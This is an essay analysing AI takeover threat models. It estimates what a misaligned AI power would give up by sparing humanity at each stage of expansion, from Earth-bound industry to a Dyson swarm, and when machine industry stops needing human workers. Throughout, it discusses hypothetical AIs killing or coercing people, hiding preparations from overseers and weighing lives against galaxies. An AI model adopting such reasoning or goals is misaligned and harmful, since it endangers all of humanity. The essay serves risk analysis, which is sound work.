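# Why sparing humanity costs an AI power most early in its expansion

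## The question: what it costs to leave humans alive, and when

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems take control of the world from human institutions. People who write about the risk disagree on whether humanity would survive one, and part of the disagreement is about how many resources it would take to keep humans alive. Humans need food, air, tolerable temperatures and a steady supply of energy, and the AI systems couldn't use those resources for anything else. The amount humans need would stay roughly the same as the AI systems' resources grew, so it would be the largest share of those resources at the start of their expansion, while their mines, factories and power plants were still on Earth.

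An AI power is any AI system, group of AI systems or faction working with them that controls its own industry and armed force. Both a rogue AI system and a general with an automated army would qualify. An AI power's resource base is the energy, matter and machines it controls at a given time. Its Earth-bound phase lasts as long as most of that base is on Earth.

An AI power that spares humanity gives up some growth as well as upkeep, the output it spends each year to keep people alive. If people are to go on living in the open, industry on Earth has a growth ceiling, a size it cannot pass without making the planet deadly to them. A power that respects the ceiling expands more slowly than one that ignores it. This lost growth is probably a larger loss than upkeep, a view Ryan Greenblatt takes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for the AI safety research group Redwood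 Research.

### What counts as sparing humanity

"Humans survive" can describe very different outcomes. Earth could stay intact, with a climate, oceans and farmland that people can live from. The outdoors could become lethal, with people living on in shelters. Or no human bodies could remain, only copies of human minds stored as data or running on computers, though nobody has yet made such a copy. Greenblatt ranks these outcomes in that order, from most to least demanding for the AI, and points out that a very weak wish to keep humans alive might not stop an AI from boiling the oceans, since it could put the survivors in a shelter first.

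The resources needed to spare humanity depend on the method. Keeping Earth intact requires industry everywhere to limit the heat it gives off, the land it covers and the gases it releases, and these limits would be much the same for a thousand people as for eight billion. Shelters let industry operate freely outside their walls, but the resources they need grow with the number of people, since each person needs food, air, water and cooling. For a running copy of a person, the requirement depends on the efficiency of computers. A human brain uses about 20 watts and a whole body about 100, so a computer as efficient as a brain could run a mind on a fifth of the power the body needs, without any farmland. A stored copy needs little more than a safe place to keep it.

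People disagree about whether the level that takes the fewest resources counts as survival. The Redwood Research notes count copying a person's mind as death if the person did not agree to it and would not accept it on reflection. Nate Soares is stricter about a related case. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) and the discussion beneath it, he considers an AI that cares about something resembling humans and builds an optimised imitation of them, and he would still say that it had killed us. Two people can therefore give very different odds of human survival while expecting the same physical events, and an estimate of the resources needed to spare humans means little unless it specifies the level.

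### From one planet's energy to a star's

Energy is a convenient measure of a resource base because mining, smelting, computing and transport all use it. Three quantities mark the stages of an expansion.

Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts (2 × 10¹³ watts), according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. That is about 2,500 watts per person, including all industry and transport.

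Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly 8,500 times the power humanity uses. In an interview about an economy in which AI does most of the work, Wiblin and Shulman say that capturing 5 or 10 per cent of this sunlight would provide about a million watts for every person now alive. With machines as efficient as biology, that would run the equivalent of 50,000 human brains, or 10,000 human-sized robots, per person. An AI power could therefore grow enormously without leaving the planet.

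The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly two billion times what Earth intercepts. An AI power would need a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, to collect most of that energy.

These can be compared with a fixed power requirement. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky multiplies 100 watts by the number of people alive and calculates that running every human body takes 800 gigawatts.

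| Resource base | Power | Doublings from today | 800 gigawatts as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ W | 0 | 4 per cent |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | about 13 | about 5 parts in a million |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | about 44 | about 2 parts in a quadrillion |

The 800 gigawatts is a minimum, because crops store only a small part of the sunlight that falls on them, and people in shelters would also need pumps, lamps and cooling. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, it would be about one part in two thousand of the sunlight reaching Earth. Keeping people alive in shelters therefore takes only a small share of the energy available to an AI power well before it leaves the planet.

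Keeping Earth intact requires letting most of its sunlight continue to fall on forests, oceans and fields much as it does today. That sunlight is most of the energy a power confined to Earth could ever collect there, but only about one part in two billion of the energy available to a power that controls the Sun. The claim that timing matters is therefore much stronger for an intact Earth than for shelters or copies.

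### Counting in doublings

Exponential growth makes the last two rows of the table closer to the first than they look. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If an industrial base starts at size P and doubles every T years, then after t years its size is P × 2^(t/T). For example, if robot factories double in number every year by building more robot factories, one factory becomes 1,024 after ten years, half of them built in the final year.

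Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if production doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival produces four times as much.

The number of doublings between two sizes is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. All the sunlight reaching Earth is 8,500 times present human power use, or about 13 doublings. The Sun's whole output is about 2.2 billion times that sunlight, or 31 more doublings. Rounding hardly matters, since using Binder's figure of 18 terawatts for present use instead of 20 changes the count by only about a seventh of a doubling.

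The time 13 doublings take depends on the growth rate. Energy use now grows about tenfold per century, which is one doubling every 30 years. Energy Central extends this trend and finds that in about 400 years humanity would use more than all the sunlight reaching Earth. With a doubling every year, which is Binder's rough estimate for a fully automated economy, the same growth would take 13 years.

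Neither figure is a forecast. Doubling times would change along the way, and a power that wanted to keep Earth livable would have to stop expanding there long before it used all the planet's sunlight. Still, at most 13 of the 44 doublings can run on the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the other 31 need energy from elsewhere. A power and the humans it might spare compete for the same planet during those first 13 doublings.

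### Price, motive and rivals

Arguments about whether an AI power would leave humans alive tend to mix three separate questions: how much the power would give up by sparing them, whether it cares enough to accept that loss, and whether a rival would punish it for doing so.

The cost of leaving humans alive is, at least in principle, a matter of physics and engineering. It includes items that are easy to forget, such as security. Soares argues that a humanity able to build one superintelligence could build another, and that taking humans apart looks easier than watching them forever. A commenter in the same discussion replied that even several AI guards per person would use few resources compared with the energy people need to live. If that is right, guarding humans adds relatively little to the total, though only for a power already far stronger than they are.

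An AI power that could spare humanity at little sacrifice would still need a motive to do so. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the billionaire Bernard Arnault. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take about the same share of a Dyson swarm owner's energy as $77 is of Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks. He could spend it on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and in Yudkowsky's view, whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. I find no one in the debate who seriously denies this.

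The disagreement is over how strongly an AI would have to want humans alive in order to spare them. If sparing them takes very little, a weak preference is enough, and Greenblatt thinks a weak preference is likely. The Redwood Research notes put the chance of one at about 85 per cent, and the chance that it both exists and is enough at roughly 70 per cent, after allowing for ways it could fail to matter. A reader who commented on the notes accepted the outline of the argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and neither the notes' estimates nor the reader's are based on measurement.

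Greenblatt's list of ways a faint preference for sparing humans could fail shows that what an AI power loses by sparing them is not wholly independent of its motives. An impatient power might count a month's delay as a serious loss even if the delay makes almost no difference to it in the long run. A power might also never get round to acting on the preference, just as human organisations seldom do a good job on their smallest priorities.

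An AI power might find the resources needed to keep humans alive acceptable to give up, and want to do so, but still lose its position to a competitor that puts everything into growth. Greenblatt also names this as an exception, where several AIs are in an industrial race, cannot coordinate, and keeping humans alive would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. The last condition depends on timing, because the fraction is substantial only while the AI's resource base is small.

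### Where the argument comes from

The debate took its present shape in 2023, when Soares set out why an AI with no interest in humans would destroy them, and Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the argument needed numbers. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI a billionth of its resources or less, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by about a month. He thought humanity would most likely die after a takeover because of conflict between AI systems, in which a few days could decide how resources were divided. Soares answered that his post dealt only with indifferent AIs, and that long fights over resources seemed unlikely. In 2024 Yudkowsky argued against the hope that the size of the solar system would protect Earth, and in 2025 Greenblatt's notes estimated how much an AI would give up for each level of human survival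 and assigned probabilities to the motives. Other researchers were estimating the speed of an industrial explosion, which is very fast growth of physical production once machines build more machines without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) described its possible stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, and Binder calculated growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* from government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Most economists at the time expected AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best.

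Binder's calculation starts from data on real factories, although the forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that such work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The claim about timing has had less scrutiny. Its proponents have argued it mostly in forum posts and comment threads, often in a few sentences while making another point, and Greenblatt describes the 2025 notes as low-effort and very speculative. Nobody has observed an AI power expanding, but anyone can check the arithmetic and physics behind the claim, starting with how much an AI power would give up by sparing humans at the far end of its expansion, where the numbers are firmest.

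## The price for a power that holds the solar system

An AI power that controls the solar system has little need of Earth's mines and factories, but it still gives up some sunlight and time by keeping Earth intact. It has to let sunlight reach the planet for as long as people live there, and it will have expanded outward more slowly than if it had ruined the planet. Earth's radius and distance from the Sun are enough to calculate the lost sunlight. Estimating the effect of the delay requires some cosmology and a guess about how long the delay lasts.

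### Earth's share of the sunlight

By the time the Sun's light has travelled a distance d, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth catches the part that falls on a disc of area πR², where R is the planet's radius. Its share of all sunlight is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

Earth's radius R is 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and its distance d from the Sun is 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, so R/2d is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Squaring that gives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky uses this number as the share of sunlight a power would give up by leaving a hole in a complete Dyson swarm, so that Earth gets ordinary daylight and not just the swarm's infrared glow.

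The hole has to follow Earth round the Sun, since a hole in one fixed place would light the planet only briefly each year. The simplest solution is a permanent gap along the whole orbit. That gap is a thin band as wide as Earth, with an area of 2πd × 2R, which is R/d of the full sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. A power that built its swarm this way would give up roughly 100,000 times as much light as Earth receives, nearly all of it passing through parts of the orbit where Earth isn't.

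A swarm needn't have a permanent gap, because its owner can steer each collector separately. A collector at Mercury's distance circles the Sun in 88 days and passes between the Sun and Earth about every 116 days. It could turn edge-on for the few hours of each passage. If the collectors were very light, the pressure of sunlight could also offset part of the Sun's gravity, so they could circle more slowly and keep a gap lined up with Earth.

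These calculations treat the Sun as a point, but it is more than 100 times as wide as Earth. For the whole solar disc to be visible from Earth through a layer of collectors at Mercury's distance, a moving hole would have to cover about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the layer, and a fixed band about 0.7 per cent. Most of the light coming through would miss Earth, but a second layer farther out could catch it. An intact Earth therefore takes at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and a crude design would waste far more. People in shelters would need power but no hole in the layer.

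Sparing Earth also means leaving the chemical energy in living things unused. Soares recalls, from an old calculation he hadn't rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If he is right, burning everything alive on Earth would yield less energy than the Sun puts out in a thousandth of a second. Soares argues that an indifferent AI would burn it anyway, as long as this yielded more energy than it took to collect. Christiano, in a comment on the post, called the gain a rounding error compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping Earth livable.

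### What a delay loses

A power that wants as much matter and energy as it can get won't stop at the Sun, and beyond it lost time means lost galaxies. The expansion of space is accelerating, so galaxies keep receding past the point where a ship leaving now could catch them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how much is still within reach. Light leaving Earth today could eventually get to anything within 16.5 billion light years, measured in present distances, and that sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume goes with the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about three times the share lost from the radius:

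3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies. At that rate, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe, and a century's delay loses one part in 50 million. A power would have to wait 50 million years to lose 1 per cent.

Slower ships hardly change these shares. At a tenth of the speed of light, a power could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but it would lose about the same share of that matter by waiting a year. Ord finds that this holds for any speed above roughly 2 per cent of the speed of light.

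The calculation assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that this is not settled science. A cruder estimate gives much the same answer without that assumption. The Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years, so a power that never left the solar system and began collecting sunlight a year late would miss about one part in 5 billion of the Sun's remaining light.

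A power that stays in the solar system would lose about as much by leaving Earth its sunlight as it would from a two-year delay. By Ord's count, the reachable galaxies hold at least 10²¹ stars. A power that spreads between galaxies could give humans the whole Sun and lose less than it would by starting a thousandth of a second late.

All of this assumes a patient power, one that values a galaxy reached in ten billion years as much as one reached tomorrow. If an AI instead discounted the future by 1 per cent a year, it would count a month's delay as a loss of about one part in 1,200, some 50 million times the share of galaxies lost to the delay. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover, since they would gain less from it by their own values and would have more reason to accept a deal with humans.

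### Where the one-in-a-billion estimates come from

In the discussion beneath Soares's post, Christiano guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. At Ord's rate, a billionth corresponds to a delay of five years and a trillionth to a delay of two days. Christiano expected a delay closer to a month than a year, which falls within that range.

Greenblatt's later figures in the Redwood Research notes distinguish between levels of survival. The last column converts each share into a delay at Ord's rate.

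| What survives | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost | Delay that would lose as much |
|---|---|---|
| An intact Earth | Probably under a billionth | Under 5 years |
| People, possibly in shelters | Probably well under a billionth | Probably under a month by his own guess, very likely under a year |
| Copies of minds only | Around a trillionth, perhaps less | About 2 days |

The estimate for an intact Earth would hold even if the delay were nearly sixty times Christiano's month, but the estimate for copies has almost no room for error. Two days is very little time to find and scan eight billion people, so the trillionth is believable only if the power's industry keeps growing at close to full speed during the scanning.

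Christiano and Greenblatt estimate the delay by judgement, without deriving it from a model of industry. Christiano says that how much keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down is complicated to estimate, because it depends on how fast everything else is moving. Both expect very fast growth, which makes delays short in calendar time. If sparing Earth sets a power back by one doubling of its industry, the power loses a month if industry doubles monthly, or a year if it doubles yearly. Christiano thought the even faster growth expected at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, would imply a delay of hours or days, but he didn't find growth that fast plausible.

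The estimates also leave out any rival that could use the delay to get ahead. A power with no such rival would lose very little even if the estimates were badly wrong. With a ten-year delay, it would lose two billionths of what it could eventually reach.

Christiano thinks guarding against humans would take even fewer resources. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. But he thinks a weak AI might well kill a great many people because it couldn't otherwise be sure they wouldn't cause trouble.

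### Why a power might refuse a tiny price

A low price doesn't mean that anyone will pay it. Yudkowsky uses a calculation to support his comparison with Bernard Arnault. If Arnault gave away all of his $170 billion at random, $77 at a time, he would make about 2.2 billion gifts. There are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend $77 on, so any particular one would very probably still get nothing.

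Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that humans could buy their sunlight. People who expect this often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic rule that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia must work 26 hours without trade and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

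The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if Sylvania continues to exist and keeps its land. Freedonia might do better by taking the land. A superintelligence could presumably use Earth's sunlight to make more of what it wants than humans could make for it, and in that case no trade would leave it better off than seizing the sunlight. Yudkowsky notes that horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work didn't always cover the cost of their hay.

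He also argues that the size of the solar system doesn't help humanity, because if someone could make an AI care about people, a fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth would be enough to run every human body. This is right about an AI that cares a great deal and about one that doesn't care at all. But for an AI that would give up a millionth of its resources for humans and not a tenth, the size of its resource base determines whether it spares them.

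Soares doubts that such an AI would set aside a millionth of its resources for humans. He thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. He thinks a weak preference about something like humans is moderately likely, but he expects it to produce an imitation of them. Similarly, humans who set out to preserve nature might remove the suffering of wild animals and adjust the rest to their taste, leaving only an imitation of it. Cows are safe for now partly because people can't yet rearrange a cow's matter into something they find more useful.

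A commenter on the post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might pick up a general norm against trampling on beings that already exist. This kind of care wouldn't lead the AI to replace humans, because the norm would give it no reason to create or improve them. The norm would protect octopus people equally well if they lived here instead. Nobody knows whether training produces such a norm in a form that survives, but the possibility shows that an AI could care slightly about humans without having a taste for human-shaped things.

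The one-in-a-billion argument may also fail if an AI's care for humans doesn't grow with its wealth. Ord (2020) says in *The precipice* that the relative loss from delay is what matters to humanity, and the argument assumes the same of an AI. But a billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies, and an AI might place a fixed value on humans that is far less than the value it places on 20 galaxies.

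A reader of the Redwood Research notes gave the example of an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. To this AI, killing everyone would be a loss of 8 billion, the value of 8 million stars. By Ord's figures, delay loses at least 6,000 stars every second, so the AI would wait only about 20 minutes for our sake, though the reader concluded that it would slow its expansion. An AI that set aside a fixed billionth of whatever it had would wait five years.

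We can infer from the estimates of a billionth or a trillionth that humans would survive only if the AI devotes a share of its resources to each thing it cares about. Greenblatt has this kind of care in mind when he says that extremely small motivations could be enough, and he grants that the result depends on the AI's exact preferences. An AI might instead rank possible universes by their total contents and assign humans a fixed value within them. Gaining resources wouldn't by itself lead that AI to protect people, because it would also have more galaxies to lose each day.

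### Slight care, and payment from others

Christiano bases his case for slight care on how people behave. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most human societies would spend far more than that on any of many causes that bring them no material return, such as protecting landscapes, not killing people they mostly don't care about, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Minds with messy preferences seem to pick up many such small concerns. Humans also made the AI and dealt with it from the start, so he thinks it is more likely to care about them than about an item drawn at random from billions, which is how Yudkowsky's calculation treats them. Christiano could see the chance of slight care being as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent.

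This argument rests on one intelligent species, which is weak evidence about machines that originated differently, but it is more evidence than anyone has for the opposing view. Soares believes that slight care is nearly as hard to produce as full alignment because of general arguments about how many goals a mind could have, and those arguments are little help in predicting which goals training on human data tends to produce.

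Greenblatt's other reason for hope is that someone else might give the AI something in return for keeping humans alive, even if it doesn't like them. In the Redwood Research notes, he mentions that aliens the AI eventually meets might want a living human civilisation and have something to trade for it. He also includes acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons. In Christiano's example, humans who kept control of their own AI, somewhere else in a large universe, could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that treat their humans kindly. An AI that can't tell whether it is in such a simulation has a reason to use a billionth of its resources to be kind.

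Greenblatt concedes that possible buyers may have better uses for their resources, and that such deals work only if the AI takes them seriously. He thinks a tiny fraction of buyers could be enough. The reader with the star example gave trade with distant humans about a 1 per cent chance of saving anyone, and dealings with aliens 5 to 10 per cent. Dealings with aliens would help only if the aliens regretted the absence of humans specifically, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it.

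Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store human brain states and sell them to aliens. He regards the theory of cooperation between parties that never meet as mumbo-jumbo, at least as far as he has looked into it. Even if the AI made such a sale, it might do little for the people alive today, because a stored scan is much easier to keep for a billion years than a population, and a buyer might be content with the scan.

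### The odds of death after a takeover

Greenblatt uses these considerations to estimate probabilities, all conditional on misaligned AIs having taken over. In the Redwood Research notes, he puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at 25 per cent and estimates that, on average across the possible outcomes, about half of the people now living would die. He reaches these figures by adding up three causes of death.

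The first is industrial expansion, the only one for which it matters much that sparing humanity would take so little of the AI's resources. He starts from his estimate of a 70 per cent chance that the AI has some slight motivation to keep humans alive and that this is enough. He also gives a 30 per cent chance to a much larger motivation, worth over a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would overcome most of the ways slight care can fail. He also allows that some AIs may not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he puts the chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people at 25 per cent, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone, and the average share of people killed this way at about 30 per cent.

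An AI might also want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them, perhaps because training left it with a distorted goal about humans. Greenblatt gives this an 8 per cent chance of causing mass death and a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction. If expansion doesn't wipe humanity out, he expects fighting during the takeover and any earlier failed attempts to kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

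The three extinction figures come to a little under 25 per cent, which he rounds up to 25. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die. This adds roughly another 25 points, bringing the average share of people killed to 50 per cent.

Close to 10 of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk thus come from an AI killing people to win or for the sake of killing. Such an AI isn't weighing the resources needed to keep people alive, so the fact that sparing Earth takes few of them does almost nothing to reduce this risk. The 15 points from expansion depend heavily on the 85 per cent chance Greenblatt gives to slight care. If that chance were instead the 10 to 15 per cent that the sceptical reader allowed, and the rest of that step stayed the same, slight care would save people from the expansion only about one time in ten.

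In an earlier comment beneath Soares's post, he gave a 50 per cent chance that the AI kills more than 99 per cent of people and, if it does, a two-thirds chance that it kills everyone. He later lowered the first estimate to about 20 per cent. Christiano, using rougher categories, puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50 per cent.

A critic of Greenblatt's notes expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. The critic puts the chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent of people at 63 per cent, the chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive remnant at 29 per cent, and the chance of anything in between at 8 per cent. These figures include futures with no takeover. If there is a takeover, the critic expects about 89 per cent of people to die on average.

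The critic's main reason is that people would fight back if industry were making the planet unlivable, and then either they would stop the AI early or it would have a motive to kill them all. Defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals hold down the deaths in an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army protects civilians until it loses. The critic also compares the situation to air crashes, most of which kill nobody, while the rest often kill everyone on board.

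The point about resistance is good, and it counts against any scenario in which billions die as an unnoticed side effect while the rest live on undisturbed. The air-crash comparison is weaker because passengers all go through the same impact, while people live on every continent under very different conditions. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, and the rest survived.

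The critic's last argument is that today's AI systems often seem confused or caught up in a malicious role when they defy their users. A system that took over in such a state might never weigh sparing people against the galaxies it stood to lose. Greenblatt includes irrational AIs in his 20 per cent chance that slight care fails, but if most AIs turn out to be irrational, that allowance is much too small.

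## How fast machine industry could multiply, and when it stops needing people

An AI power that had just taken control would still depend on people, because its computers would need electricity from power plants that people run and repair. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that killing everyone at this point would be suicide. Graphics chips last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few key firms at each step, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. Sparing humanity is therefore in the AI's interest at first. It becomes a sacrifice only after machines can do the physical work themselves, and how much the AI gives up then depends on how fast those machines multiply.

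### While machines still need people

AI Impacts argues that an AI power planning to learn how to run the supply chain after everyone was dead would be gambling its future on untested skills. Testing them beforehand would be hard to hide. People may struggle to tell whether an AI is deceiving them about its goals, but they would probably notice if it were making its own chips. The AI could also persuade or force the right people to work for it, but it would need a great many of them, in different countries. A commenter objected that the argument overstates these problems because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side. The objection is reasonable. A power could, for example, stockpile chips and guard a few power plants while it learned, which would shorten the time it depended on people but not eliminate it.

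A population of AI systems would stop depending on people once it could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026) calls such a population self-sufficient. It would need robots to mine quartz, etch chips and mend power lines, and software able to direct them. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thought self-sufficiency more likely than not by early 2036. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years.

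Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them going, roughly 1 per cent of humanity or less, so the dependence protects those workers much better than everyone else. A power would still have trouble killing the other 99 per cent, since the workers eat food that other people grow, and few of them would keep working for a power that had killed their families. The protection weakens as the number of workers needed falls, and Cotra points out that an AI that needs only hundreds or thousands of helpers might get by with people it coerces and people who join it willingly. Lee doubts the number will fall that low for a long time, because the remaining jobs are scattered. A mine in Chile, for example, would still need someone on site if robots could do only 99 per cent of the work.

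People would probably become more valuable before they became dispensable. Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin with AI-directed human labour, in which workers carry cameras and microphones and an AI tells them what to do next. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better-run firms might triple output, and people leaving office jobs for manual work might double it again. Together these multiply physical output by 12, which they round to ten. The factors are guesses based on how much today's best workers and firms outperform the average. This stage needs no new machinery, so it could come before capable robots are common. A power that killed its workers at this stage would lose nearly all of the gain.

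The advantage of keeping people then shrinks as robots take over their jobs. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three thresholds. At adequacy, machines could barely keep production going on their own. At parity, losing the AI systems would slow production more than losing the people. At supremacy, production would rise without people, because feeding and dealing with them would take away more than their work adds. Between adequacy and supremacy, an AI power could survive killing everyone but would produce less.

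Rough arithmetic suggests that supremacy might come late. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder estimates that robots and computers could replace a worker for about 8 per cent of the present wage. If human labour now costs $30 an hour, it would then be worth $2.40 an hour to the power, and a person working 2,000 hours a year would produce $4,800 worth. That is about $13 a day, which could feed several people. Upkeep alone might therefore not make workers a burden until robots became cheaper still. If keeping workers alive also slowed the growth of industry, they would become a burden much sooner, and how much sooner would depend on how fast industry could otherwise grow.

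### Growth once machines build machines

Building factories much faster than the workforce grows makes little sense today, because nobody would be available to staff them. If machines can do all the work, the only limit is how quickly they can produce more of themselves. Suppose 100 machines build 80 new ones a year while 10 wear out. If the new machines start work at once, the stock grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.7 a year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by this rate, which comes to about a year.

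A real economy has hundreds of industries that supply one another, so Binder uses input-output tables, a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In 1945 Leontief used such tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables cover 2017. They record what each industry uses up, such as steel, electricity or machining, to make a dollar's worth of output. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, Binder combines all this into a single condition for an economy that reinvests everything it makes:

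x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each of 398 industries. Of that output, industries use up Ax as supplies and use Dx to replace worn-out buildings and equipment. The rest, gBx, goes into expansion, where g is the growth rate and B gives the buildings and equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. Solving the equation gives the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which all the industries can keep growing together without running short of each other's products.

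The solution also gives the mix of industries that can grow this fast. Construction rises from about 5 per cent of output today to 20 per cent, machinery from 1 per cent to 17 per cent, and basic metals from 0.6 per cent to 7 per cent. Restaurants and hospitals play almost no part, since they don't help make machines.

If labour cost nothing and plants kept their present hours, the rate would be 0.61 a year. Running every plant as factories run in wartime, with stops only for maintenance and cooling, would raise it to 0.85. If no plant ever stopped, it would be 1.38, which Binder treats as a theoretical maximum. An automated economy would probably fall between 0.85 and 1.38. Binder then accounts for three things that lower the rate.

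Replacing human labour with robots and computers has a cost. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four people, and that a server with eight graphics chips, costing $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces more than a hundred. These costs lower the wartime rate only from 0.85 to 0.79, since robots and data centres together make up about 2 per cent of the fastest-growing economy's output. Binder has since written that even a tenfold increase in these costs wouldn't affect growth significantly, but in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* it cuts the rate from 0.79 to 0.46. The cost of computing is especially uncertain because it rests on an estimate of the human brain's processing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way. Replying to comments on the paper, Binder accepts that if AI systems needed a thousand times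 as much computing, this could slow growth considerably, though probably not for long.

Mining gets harder as the best deposits run out. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today, and halving it means processing twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of machines and buildings would require about that much new copper again. Binder doubles the equipment that mining and drilling need, which brings the wartime rate down to 0.70. Most of that reduction comes from oil and gas, not metals. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

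Construction takes time, during which the materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. In a toy economy with only one kind of machine, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

where a is the rate without delays and L is the delay in years. With a at 0.8 and a six-month delay, g is about 0.59. If machines became ten times as productive and the delay stayed the same, g would only rise to 2.4, about four times as fast. Delays therefore matter more the faster an economy grows. For the full model, Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

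| Costs included so far | Wartime hours: rate per year | Doubling time | No stops at all: rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Harder mining and drilling | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |

With all these costs included, industry doubles every 9 to 14 months using production methods that already exist. This result doesn't depend much on using American data. A coarser version of the calculation for other rich countries, with free labour and present working hours, gives growth rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The calculation's main weakness, for an AI power planning to fill a planet, is that it covers only the beginning of the expansion. Binder's estimates of mining costs stop at an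 economy ten times the present size, which is a little over three doublings. Going from present energy use to all the sunlight reaching Earth would take about 13 doublings.

The rates also apply only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder models the change from today's mix and finds that the first doubling of energy production would probably take four to five years. In one typical case it takes 4.3 years, and the next doubling takes 2.3. Machinery and metals can double within months because the United States now makes so little of them, but power plants are slow to build and the country already has many.

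This model assumes that Americans keep consuming as much as they do today, so it shows roughly how much of its output an AI power would need to keep its humans comfortable. In the version with wartime hours and no construction delays, consumption falls below 40 per cent of output by the second year and approaches 10 per cent by the fourth. Binder doesn't think a real economy would hold consumption down for so long, but an AI power might. Tearing down homes and shops for materials would bring the first doubling forward by a few months at most, as long as people kept what they need to live as they do now.

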